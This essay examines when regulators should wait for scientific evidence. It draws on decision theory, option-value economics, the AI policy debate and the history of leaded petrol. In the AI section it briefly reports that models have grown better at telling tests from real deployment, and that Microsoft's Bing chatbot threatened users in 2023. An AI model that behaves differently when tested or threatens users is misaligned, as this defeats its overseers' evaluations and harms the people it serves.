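# When regulation waits for scientific evidence: the record of deferral, and rising stakes in AI

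## What it means to make regulation wait for evidence

Regulators often suspect that a product is harmful years before anyone can prove it. Some cancers appear decades after exposure, and illnesses near a source of pollution usually have other possible causes, so proof can take a generation of research. Some governments restrict a product on suspicion and lift the restriction if the suspicion proves wrong, while others let people keep making and selling it and postpone binding rules until the evidence of harm reaches a certain level. Legislators now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), where many researchers worry about harms that have not yet happened.

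Critics of waiting for evidence say it leads to long delays, even after the evidence has come in. Defenders say it spares society expensive rules against dangers that do not exist. There is some evidence on both claims in the histories of leaded petrol, benzene, saccharin, the ozone layer, acid rain and climate policy, and in the recent conduct of AI companies and the state of California.

### Thresholds, triggers and defaults

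An *evidence threshold* is the amount or kind of evidence that must exist before a government adopts a binding rule or lets it take effect. For a new industrial solvent that a few doctors suspect of causing cancer, the threshold might be two independent studies that find extra cancers among exposed workers. A *trigger rule* is a law, policy or pledge that specifies in advance both the threshold and the action that follows. For the solvent, it might require sales to end within a year if two such studies appear. *Open-ended deferral* means postponing action for "more research" without saying what finding would end the wait. A minister who announces only that the solvent needs further study is deferring in this way.

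The *default* is what people may do while the evidence is incomplete. For the solvent, the default is that factories may keep using it. For a new medicine, the default is usually the opposite, and a company may not sell the drug until it has shown that it is safe. Defaults matter because they determine who loses when research is slow. A manufacturer has little reason to hurry the studies if it can sell in the meantime, but it has a strong reason to fund them if it must wait for permission.

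The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. Some officials will accept animal experiments or a physical model of how the damage would occur, and others want to see injured people. Waiting for injuries delays action on a slow poison while people die, and it means that a hazard that would strike all at once could be regulated only after the disaster.

### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever sets a threshold risks two errors. A *false alarm* is a suspected hazard that later evidence shows to be absent or negligible. A *missed hazard* is a real one that stays unregulated because officials judged the evidence insufficient. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. Lowering it does the reverse, and only better research reduces both errors.

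The environmental economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators should balance the losses from missed hazards and false alarms instead of trying to eliminate one kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the loss from missing it and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from regulating and *pM* from leaving the product alone, so regulating is better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). That threshold is 10 per cent if the loss from a missed hazard is nine times the loss from a false alarm, and 90 per cent if the reverse is true. Page thought that environmental risks mostly resemble the 10 per cent case.

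So a demand for near-certain proof implies a judgement about costs, even if the person making it has not considered them. However, the formula treats the decision as final, while a regulator who waits may learn more before committing to anything expensive. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting.

The two errors are hard to count fairly. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner count a case as a regulatory false alarm only if authorities took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. The artificial sweetener saccharin qualifies as a false alarm. The standard is demanding because scientists can seldom prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not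 carcinogenic. They also describe the case made by critics of precaution, who point to the losses restrictions can cause, such as the health or economic benefits a restricted product would have brought. Those losses rarely appear in statistics, because nobody records which people would have lived longer if a regulator had been bolder.

### Precaution and the dilemma of control

Governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rule, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is the best-known version of the *precautionary principle*. Article 3.3 of the climate convention, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, contains nearly the same sentence,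 with "should" in place of Rio's "shall". It adds that climate policies should secure "global benefits at the lowest possible cost".

Both texts are weaker than the principle's supporters and critics tend to suppose. They rule out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Somebody must still show that a threat exists, that the damage would be serious or irreversible, and that the proposed measure is worth its cost. The principle therefore lowers the evidence threshold, but neither text specifies by how much. A government that prefers to wait can accept Principle 15 in full and still argue that a measure is not cost-effective. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) repeats the slightly more definite advice of the agency's first volume (2001) that officials should act on "reasonable grounds for concern" to avoid "paralysis by analysis". This standard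 still leaves much to officials' judgment.

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty with precaution. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Factories, jobs and habits have by then developed around the technology, and companies and customers will fight to keep it.

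Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite his dilemma and neglect his remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on one, and to prefer decisions that are cheap to reverse if mistaken. A system of many small plants, for instance, is easier to change than one with a few giant plants and specialised infrastructure.

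Experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma alone would suggest. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, industrial democracies have managed many hazards well, especially where a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism. Engineers may not foresee how people will use a new engine, for example, but they know what its exhaust does. In such cases regulation lags and then catches up, as it did with pollution from cars. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest instance of his dilemma, went better than he feared because engineers built in layers of protection in advance and a small number of technically competent operators ran the plants.

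According to the article, catching up works only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly during the lag. The article also lists the kinds of risk that societies handle badly, including newly identified causal mechanisms, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI seems to fit all of these descriptions.

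### The dispute over AI

In AI policy, Collingridge's problem is now called the *evidence dilemma*. The term comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 wording, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was starker and included the possibility that waiting might "even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities leapt ahead.

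Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two main causes. The scientific cause is that developers cannot reliably predict a new model's capabilities, and tests before release do not reliably show how it will behave in use, partly because models have become better at telling a test from real deployment. The other cause is that AI companies know things outsiders do not, such as what data they trained a model on and how it did in internal safety tests. Competition makes the dilemma worse, and so do slow institutions, because a major law typically takes years while the best systems improve from month to month.

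Too much information of the wrong sort can also harm outsiders. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that people submit to American regulators in public comments. It draws on earlier work about "information capture", in which regulated parties gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

Several prominent people have concluded that governments should hold off. In 2024 members of Congress including Zoe Lofgren told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Newsom appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the safety bill at issue. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood the *marginal risk* of AI, the risk it adds to that of existing computer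 systems, but did not say how much understanding would be enough. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that because there are no past data on catastrophes from human-level AI, estimates of their probability mean little and governments should not base policy on them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to argue against them. They argue that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 argument against climate action next to the congressional letter on AI, remove the words that would identify each topic, and ask readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is real, but it shows less than it seems to, because someone who opposed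 restrictions on saccharin could have used the same sentences and been right.

Their argument about bias in the evidence is stronger. A policy based on existing evidence inherits its biases, and in AI the companies facing regulation shape a lot of that evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top twenty organisations by number of papers at a leading AI conference that year. Some effects are also harder to measure than others, and a record without accidents can mislead, as when engineers discounted warnings about the space shuttle *Challenger* after nine successful launches. Casper and colleagues also describe a neglected legal problem. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products,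 because an opposing lawyer may later find the document. Unless the law requires such records, a company therefore has a reason not to produce the evidence legislators are waiting for.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits food manufacturers. *Process* regulation governs how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. The paper concedes that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, although not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules would help reduce the ignorance. They list fifteen measures, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and reports of serious incidents. By their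 count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place, and the United States had one.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration duty "practically negligible", mostly some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration, but it is less obvious for independent risk assessments, which cost money and require giving outsiders access to valuable secrets. The paper's main response is that the largest developers had already promised to do similar things. Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if legislators go further because of what the reports show, evidence-based policy has worked as intended.

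Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, gave the best statement of the opposing view in the journal *Science* in July 2025, where they argued for evidence-based AI policy. They want scientific understanding to inform policy, with attention to marginal risk, and they want policy to speed up the production of evidence. They note that fields differ over what counts as evidence. Health officials look for randomised trials, while economic officials will act on a theoretical forecast. They also warn that people have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Their view is less opposed than one might expect, since most of what they propose overlaps with the fifteen measures. Their recommendations include testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after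 release and legal protection for independent researchers.

In an earlier article, from 2024, Bommasani and a similar group had been more guarded. They called for a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursued "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues objected that the article's milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them, and that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The later *Science* article lists its authors' positions at AI companies. Bommasani and Casper have since both served in the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

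The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Both camps would require companies to produce information now. They disagree about imposing costly restrictions while the information is incomplete, and neither says how much evidence would be enough to justify them. Bommasani and his co-authors point towards a way to settle this. They note that officials in other fields, such as disaster policy, write "if-then" protocols that match possible findings to responses, so that people who disagree about whether the evidence will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Such a protocol is a trigger rule, and several AI companies have written their own for dangerous capabilities.

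Evidence can also arrive faster than legislators can debate, draft and pass a law. In July 2025 the *Science* article listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence. Seven months later, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted cybersecurity among the areas with robust evidence, and reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations.

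### Five dates

People who complain about delay usually cite one large number, such as the years between the first warning and the ban. That number combines several waits with different causes, and five dates are enough to separate them. The years in the table are for the imaginary solvent.

| Date | What happens | Solvent |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | A doctor, scientist or official puts the suspicion on record | 1950 |
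| Threshold stated | A government or company says what evidence would lead to action | 1960 |
| Threshold met | That evidence exists | 1975 |
| Binding rule adopted | A legislature or agency passes the rule | 1981 |
| Rule in force | Producers must comply | 1985 |

The *evidence wait* is the time from when someone states the threshold until evidence meets it, in this case fifteen years. The *response lag* is the time from then until a binding rule is in force, in this case ten years. A long evidence wait suggests that the research was slow or the threshold was high. A long response lag means that officials took years to act after they had the proof they had asked for, perhaps because of lawsuits, lobbying or a generous phase-in period. The threshold cannot have caused the ten-year delay before anyone stated it.

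The European Environment Agency set a precedent for this method when it gave every case-study author the same set of questions. According to slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, these included when the first plausible early warning came and what societies did with the knowledge. All fourteen cases in the agency's first volume were missed hazards. Choosing cases this way can mislead, because anyone who looks back from a proven disaster will find an early warning somewhere. People also issued warnings about harmless products, but historians have less reason to look for those. The agency recognised this gap and commissioned Hansen and Tickner's study of false alarms for the second volume.

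Real cases rarely fit the table neatly. Under open-ended deferral, nobody states a threshold, so the evidence wait has no starting point and, in principle, no end. In other cases, the parties disagree about whether the evidence has met the threshold, or officials raise the threshold when the evidence gets close to it. The fairest date for "threshold met" is probably when the body that set the test, or a scientific panel it had agreed to trust, said the evidence had met it. If neither did, the date is a matter of judgement and the response lag is only approximate.

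Even perfect dates would not show whether the threshold caused the delay, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The government might have regulated the solvent in 1960. It might also have done nothing until 1995, because campaigners would have had no stated threshold to hold officials to. Or it might have passed a hasty rule in 1960 that pushed factories towards a worse substitute. Comparisons help somewhat, for example between countries that acted at different times on the same chemical, or between one agency's decisions before and after a court changed its burden of proof. But countries that act early differ from countries that act late in many other ways, and a handful of well-known cases can show how a delay came about but not how often thresholds cause one.

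## When waiting pays, and when it does not

Economists first worked out the option value of waiting in decisions about wild land, where it favoured conservation.

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it in its natural state. An owner who preserves a wilderness can still build on it after learning that few people care about it, but building cannot be undone if people turn out to treasure what was lost. The benefits of building should therefore have to outweigh the value of keeping that choice open, as well as the other drawbacks of building. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in the same year. Economists call this advantage of preservation *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible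 commitment.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in a 1994 book. A company that builds a specialised factory cannot get its money back if demand collapses, so it should wait until it expects a return that more than covers the cost. Their measure differs slightly from quasi-option value. According to Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to preserve, while Dixit and Pindyck's version is the net gain from waiting. A regulator considering a delay needs to know the net gain.

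In both cases, the reason to wait is that an action cannot be undone, whether it is building in the wilderness or spending money on the factory. Adopting a pollution rule and delaying it can both have irreversible effects, because money spent on compliance cannot be recovered and pollution can do permanent damage.

### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explained that one of the two irreversibilities favours waiting and the other favours acting early. If a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, and the smoke then turns out to do little harm, the money spent on the equipment is lost. But acidified lakes may never recover, and greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so early action has a benefit that later action cannot provide. Standard cost-benefit analysis ignores both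 effects and can therefore recommend a rule too early or too late.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, showed with a numerical example that the balance between them can be close. In the example, a rule that ends all emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the yearly damage per ton will settle at either $10 or $30, with equal odds. On average the rule prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so by a standard analysis, it should be adopted at once.

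Waiting ten years is slightly better, by $87 million. It replaces a certain cost of $2 billion today with an even chance of paying it in ten years, which saves $1.33 billion at a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. But ten more years of emissions cost society $824 million, and there is an expected cost of $419 million from the emissions that continue if the damage turns out low and the government never acts. Pindyck then changed one assumption at a time.

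| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollutant decays by 1 per cent a year instead of 2 | Act now | $162 million |
| The damage settles at $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |
| The government can recover 90 per cent of the cost by repealing the rule | Act now | $98 million |

In the third row, the worst case is worse, yet the argument for waiting is stronger. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle". If the bad outcome occurs, the government will want the rule whether or not it waited. Waiting helps only if the good outcome occurs, so the better that outcome is, the more a delay is worth.

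The principle is easy to misuse, because it holds only if the average expected damage stays the same. Parson and Karwat (2011), in *Sequential Climate Change Policy*, point out that adding a possible disaster to a forecast normally raises that average, which strengthens the case for acting. Someone who says "the science is uncertain, so we should wait" is assuming that the damage could turn out either lower or higher than expected. If the new uncertainty is mostly about how bad the damage could get, it is a reason to act sooner.

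Pindyck also let the government choose how far to cut emissions, with each further cut costing more than the last. Waiting was worth $68 million more than acting when the first ton cost $4,000 to eliminate, but acting was worth $76 million more when the first ton cost $1,000. A government can reasonably take the cheap steps early even if it is right to postpone the expensive ones.

In a fuller version of the model, the government could act at any time. Under his main assumptions, Pindyck found that it should wait until the expected benefits were more than twice the cost. This is good support for high evidence thresholds, but it depends on assuming that the costs can't be recovered and the rule won't be repealed. Pindyck concedes that assuming complete irreversibility may be extreme.

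### Is expecting to learn more a reason to wait?

Suppose two countries know equally little about a pollutant today, but in one of them research will settle the question before the next decision. Economists studied this problem for much of the 1990s and found that the country expecting an answer could have reason to regulate less in the meantime, as seems natural, or to regulate more.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning implies that if pollution is irreversible, a country that expects to learn more should pollute less now, so that it can still use what it learns. In 1980 Larry Epstein showed that this holds only under special conditions. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers two irreversibilities with opposing effects. A country may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment goes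 to waste. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning justified lower emissions today if pollution control had no sunk costs, but the effect on emissions was ambiguous if it had some.

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether the prospect of learning calls for larger or smaller emissions cuts today. In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph added learning to an existing numerical model of warming and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information meant cutting emissions less today. Alistair Ulph told Times Higher Education that cuts would raise fuel prices, which "could be politically very dangerous", and that later measures would cost less than people expected. His claim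 about the cost of later measures is a forecast about technology and does not follow from the theory of learning.

Whether waiting pays also depends on attitudes to risk. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled a product whose harm depends on the total amount people have used. In the model, the function *v* turns consumption into wellbeing. Risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly people respond to an uncertain future by saving more. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better science justifies more prevention today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

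Two effects compete in their model. Better information will let people use the product more efficiently, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their future decisions will also vary more with what they learn, and prudent people prepare for that variation. In the form of *v* that economists use most, risk aversion at consumption level *c* is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, where γ (gamma) is a constant, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so they don't settle whether the condition holds in practice.

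In *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, Webster (2000; published in *The Energy Journal* in 2002) proved that future learning is irrelevant to today's decision unless that decision changes the cost of cutting emissions further later. In symbols, if *C*₂ is the total cost in the second period and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the emissions allowed in each period, learning makes no difference to the best *x*₁ when ∂²*C*₂/∂*x*₁∂*x*₂ = 0. A power station built today links the two periods because it makes emissions cuts more expensive for as long as it stands.

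If the prospect of learning more affects how strict limits should be today, the direction depends on whether a government is likely to regret spending too much on a minor problem more than doing too little about a serious one. Webster argued that the prospect of learning tends to favour stricter limits today when people expect modest damage but see a small chance of severe damage, and looser limits when they expect severe damage but see a small chance that it will be modest.

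He tested this on a climate and economic model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which rich countries chose one policy for 2010 to 2019 and another for the rest of the century. Using probabilities from expert judgements, he calculated an 80 per cent chance of learning that damage would be milder than expected and a 14 per cent chance of learning that it would be worse. Yet the best policy for the first decade was to set no limits, whether or not anyone would learn anything. Learning changed the best policy only when he set the probabilities far from what experts believed.

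Other researchers had also found no effect, but explained it differently. Kolstad and the Ulphs thought irreversibility had no effect in their models because no news would be bad enough to make people want emissions below zero. Gollier and colleagues noted that many climate models set γ at exactly 1, where learning makes no difference. Webster's model minimised expected losses, so γ cannot account for his result. He attributed it to weak links between the periods. When he added a strong link, by assuming that limits today would make cheap clean technology more likely later, learning did change the best first step. It made the initial limits stricter when expected damage was moderate and looser when it was high.

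Webster concluded that people who argue over whether to act now or wait to learn more are really disagreeing about how bad the damage will be and how much it will cost to prevent, rather than about learning. I think this describes many disputes over evidence thresholds, where both sides expect research to continue.

Parson and Karwat go further, writing that every study with several decision dates still justifies some immediate action, but Webster's result, with no limits in the first decade, is an exception.

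### Starting small and revising

Governments can also adopt an initial policy and plan to revise it. Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared two policies for 1992 to 2002: a moderate one that relied on saving energy, and an aggressive one that also switched to cleaner fuels. After 2002, both followed the cheapest path that would keep warming below a chosen limit.

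Which start was cheaper depended on that limit and on *climate sensitivity*, the warming that results from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If sensitivity was 2.5 °C, the moderate start was cheaper for limits above 2.1 °C, and the aggressive start was cheaper for tighter ones. That threshold rose to 2.9 °C if sensitivity was 4.5 °C. It fell to 1.5 °C if sensitivity was 1.5 °C, and to 0.9 °C if sensitivity was 0.5 °C. A government aiming to limit warming to 2 °C would therefore have saved money with the aggressive start if sensitivity was 2.5 °C or 4.5 °C.

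Pindyck cites the study as evidence that waiting for information can be desirable, but it gives only limited support for that because both options began cutting emissions immediately. A follow-up, *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices* (Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt, 1994), added sudden shifts, such as a change in ocean circulation. These raised long-term costs but barely changed the fairly small cost difference between the two options. Cheaper technology saved a lot of money under either option. *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* (Lempert and Hammitt, 1993) accordingly put research, institutional reform and technical aid to poorer countries ahead of binding targets, so that the world could make large cuts later if needed.

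Starting with mild policies may not reduce the severity of the measures needed later. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Jessica Green, University of Toronto, 2026) used a model of the United States to examine climate policies that begin with subsidies. In the model, reaching the same long-term result still required later penalties about as large as those in a plan that began with penalties.

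### An example with growing harm

The models so far mostly concern how uncertain the harm is and how long it lasts. A simpler example shows the effect of harm that grows during the wait. Suppose a hazard is real with probability 0.3. A rule costs 10 per period and removes the harm completely. Without the rule, a real hazard does harm of 20 in period one and 20*g* in period two, so *g* measures the rising stakes. With probability *q*, evidence shows by period two whether the hazard is real. Otherwise, the government keeps its period-one policy.

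The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × [20 + 10*q* + (1 − *q*) × 20*g*].

If the hazard is real, people suffer the initial harm of 20 whatever happens. The government then either gets its evidence and adopts the rule at a cost of 10, or gets no evidence and lets the larger harm occur.

The expected cost of acting now, with repeal if evidence disproves the hazard, is

10 + 3 + 7(1 − *q*).

The 10 is the cost of the rule in period one. The 3 is the expected cost of keeping the rule in period two because the hazard is real. The last term is the expected cost of keeping it in period two when the hazard is a false alarm but no evidence has shown this.

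| Chance that evidence settles the matter (*q*) | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting if harm stays level (*g* = 1) | Cost of waiting if harm triples (*g* = 3) | Waiting wins while *g* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 10.5 | about 8.3 |

If the harm stays level, waiting is clearly the better choice in every row, so defenders of waiting are right about hazards of this kind. If the harm grows enough, waiting becomes the worse choice, and how much growth that takes depends on *q*, the government's chance of getting its evidence. With a 90 per cent chance, the government still does better by waiting if the harm grows eightfold. With a 50 per cent chance, waiting and acting at once are equally good if the harm triples.

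A stricter evidence threshold lowers *q*, because fewer findings will meet it in time. The same growth in harm then weakens the case for waiting more than it would under a looser threshold. Officials therefore need a better reason to demand near-certain proof when a hazard is growing fast than when it is stable.

Much of the danger comes from assuming that the government does nothing in period two if the evidence is missing. It could instead set a *backstop date*, so that the rule takes effect in period two unless evidence has disproved the hazard. Waiting then costs 16 − 7*q*, which is always 4 less than acting now, however large *g* is. Both choices lead to the same policy in period two, so they differ only in period one, when the rule costs 10 and the expected harm is 6. Webster's result holds again because the first decision no longer affects the second. The result fails if the harm jumps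 before the backstop date, or if the rule has become more expensive or less effective by then, as Collingridge feared.

### What the example leaves out

The example compares average losses, so it does not account for *risk aversion*. When *q* is 0.5 and the harm triples, both choices have an average loss of 16.5. But the loss from acting now is never more than 20, while waiting carries a 15 per cent chance of a loss of 80. Most people would accept a somewhat higher average loss to avoid that risk.

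The example also treats growth in harm as a known number. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the harm stays level and a 10 per cent chance that it grows fiftyfold. The average *g* is then 5.9, and acting now is the better choice at *q* = 0.5, even though the harm will probably not grow at all. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, call such unlikely but very damaging outcomes the most important causes for concern about the climate. Such outcomes are also hard to learn about. Finally, the example assumes that evidence is always correct when it comes, but Parson and Karwat note that research can lead scientists further from the truth for years, as it once did with forecasts of ozone loss.

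The model also omits partial measures, some of which would raise *q*. If the harm is going to triple, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the cost of waiting from 16.5 to 10.5. If a duty to test products and report the results raised *q* that much, it would be worth having at any total cost below 6. This supports the view of Casper and his co-authors that ignorance is a reason to adopt rules that produce information.

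Finally, the example assumes that the government can repeal a rule as soon as evidence disproves the hazard. Real rules build up staff, equipment and supporters that make repeal harder, and Pindyck observes that governments find it hard both to adopt policies and to change them. If repeal were impossible, acting now would always cost 20. Waiting would then be better until *g* reached about 4.2 at *q* = 0.5, and about 18.8 at *q* = 0.9. The difficulty of adopting rules, however, favors acting sooner. Parson and Karwat describe later work by Webster which found that obstacles to tightening a policy in future are a reason to start with a stricter one. They add that people who see a brief political opening should do more with it than they would if they expected another.

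## Leaded petrol and the promise to stop if harm was shown

In 1925 a scientist speaking for the American makers of leaded petrol promised that sales would stop if anyone showed that the fuel endangered the public. The promise was an early trigger rule, though it had no legal force. Leaded petrol stayed on the American market for most of the next seventy years.

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid additive that prevents engine knock, the hammering sound of fuel burning too fast in the cylinder. Preventing knock let carmakers build engines that compressed the fuel more and got more power and distance from each gallon. Chemists at General Motors discovered the effect in the early 1920s, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

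The first warning about leaded petrol came in October 1922, before it went on sale, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the U.S. Public Health Service about "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. In *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), Rosner and Markowitz traced the response to the letter in the government's archives. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont about the risk, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had done any experiments, but that he expected the average street to be free of detectable lead.

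General Motors then paid the U.S. Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By the autumn of 1924 the contract gave the manufacturer the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

### The deaths of 1924 and the pledge of 1925

In late October 1924, five workers died within days at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Death counts vary. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* lists seven deaths at Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. But the dead men had handled the concentrated lead additive, which made up only about one part in 1,300 of the petrol drivers burned, so their deaths did not show how exhaust would affect people in the street.

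The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell tetraethyl lead, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought industry, scientists and trade unions together in Washington. He opened the meeting by explaining that no federal law let him restrict the additive even if it proved harmful, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925).

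Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, used his measurements of carbon monoxide in New York traffic to calculate that a person on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours if all the traffic burned leaded fuel. That was half the daily dose that one toxicologist thought almost certain to cause poisoning. A month earlier, in a speech that *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reprints in part, Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

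Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, told the conference that lead accumulates slowly and seldom causes striking symptoms. She asked chemists to find another way to prevent engine knock. She pointed out that after twelve deaths, Britain had replaced a toxic varnish on its warplanes in the middle of the war. Ethyl's president, Charles Kettering, had said earlier that day that alcohols and some other fuels also ran without knocking at high compression.

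Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said the company must go by "not fears but facts". Robert Kehoe, a pathologist who advised the company, promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard in handling the petrol, or "an actual danger to the public", distribution would "be discontinued from that moment".

Kehoe named the action and its timing, but he did not say what would count as an actual danger or who would decide. The threshold was unclear even within the company. That same afternoon another Ethyl executive, E. W. Webb, said the firm had promised to stop if there was "any indication of a public hazard", a much lower threshold. Henderson's arithmetic might have met Webb's threshold immediately, but it did not meet Kehoe's.

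The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, who were to report by January if possible. It wanted their work funded only with public money.

### What the committee tested

The committee's investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where motorists had used leaded petrol longest (U.S. Public Health Service, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, 1926).

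| Group | Men | Work | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers | Ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drivers | Leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Garage and fuel workers | Ordinary petrol |
| D | 57 | Garage and fuel workers | Leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Factory workers | Heavy lead dust |

The study was careful by the standards of the day. The doctors who examined the men did not know which group each belonged to. They measured lead in the men's faeces and counted stippled (speckled) red blood cells, which can be an early sign that the body is absorbing lead. The two groups of drivers had almost identical results. The garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not. Fifteen per cent of those handling it exceeded the investigators' threshold of 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with more than 80 per cent of the factory workers. None of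 the drivers or garage workers had clear symptoms of lead poisoning.

Sales of leaded petrol resumed after the committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" it, provided that states regulated it properly.

The men's exposure had typically lasted about two years, and all of them were adults fit enough to work. Both groups of drivers worked in Dayton, so comparing them could not reveal any harm from air they all breathed. Even the men who drove on ordinary petrol had lead in their bodies, and the investigators could not identify its source. The committee admitted that it had no comparable blood counts from people who were neither drivers nor garage workers, so it could not tell whether the slight stippling in both groups meant anything.

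The committee also warned that longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and that wide use of leaded petrol might create conditions quite unlike those in Ohio. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

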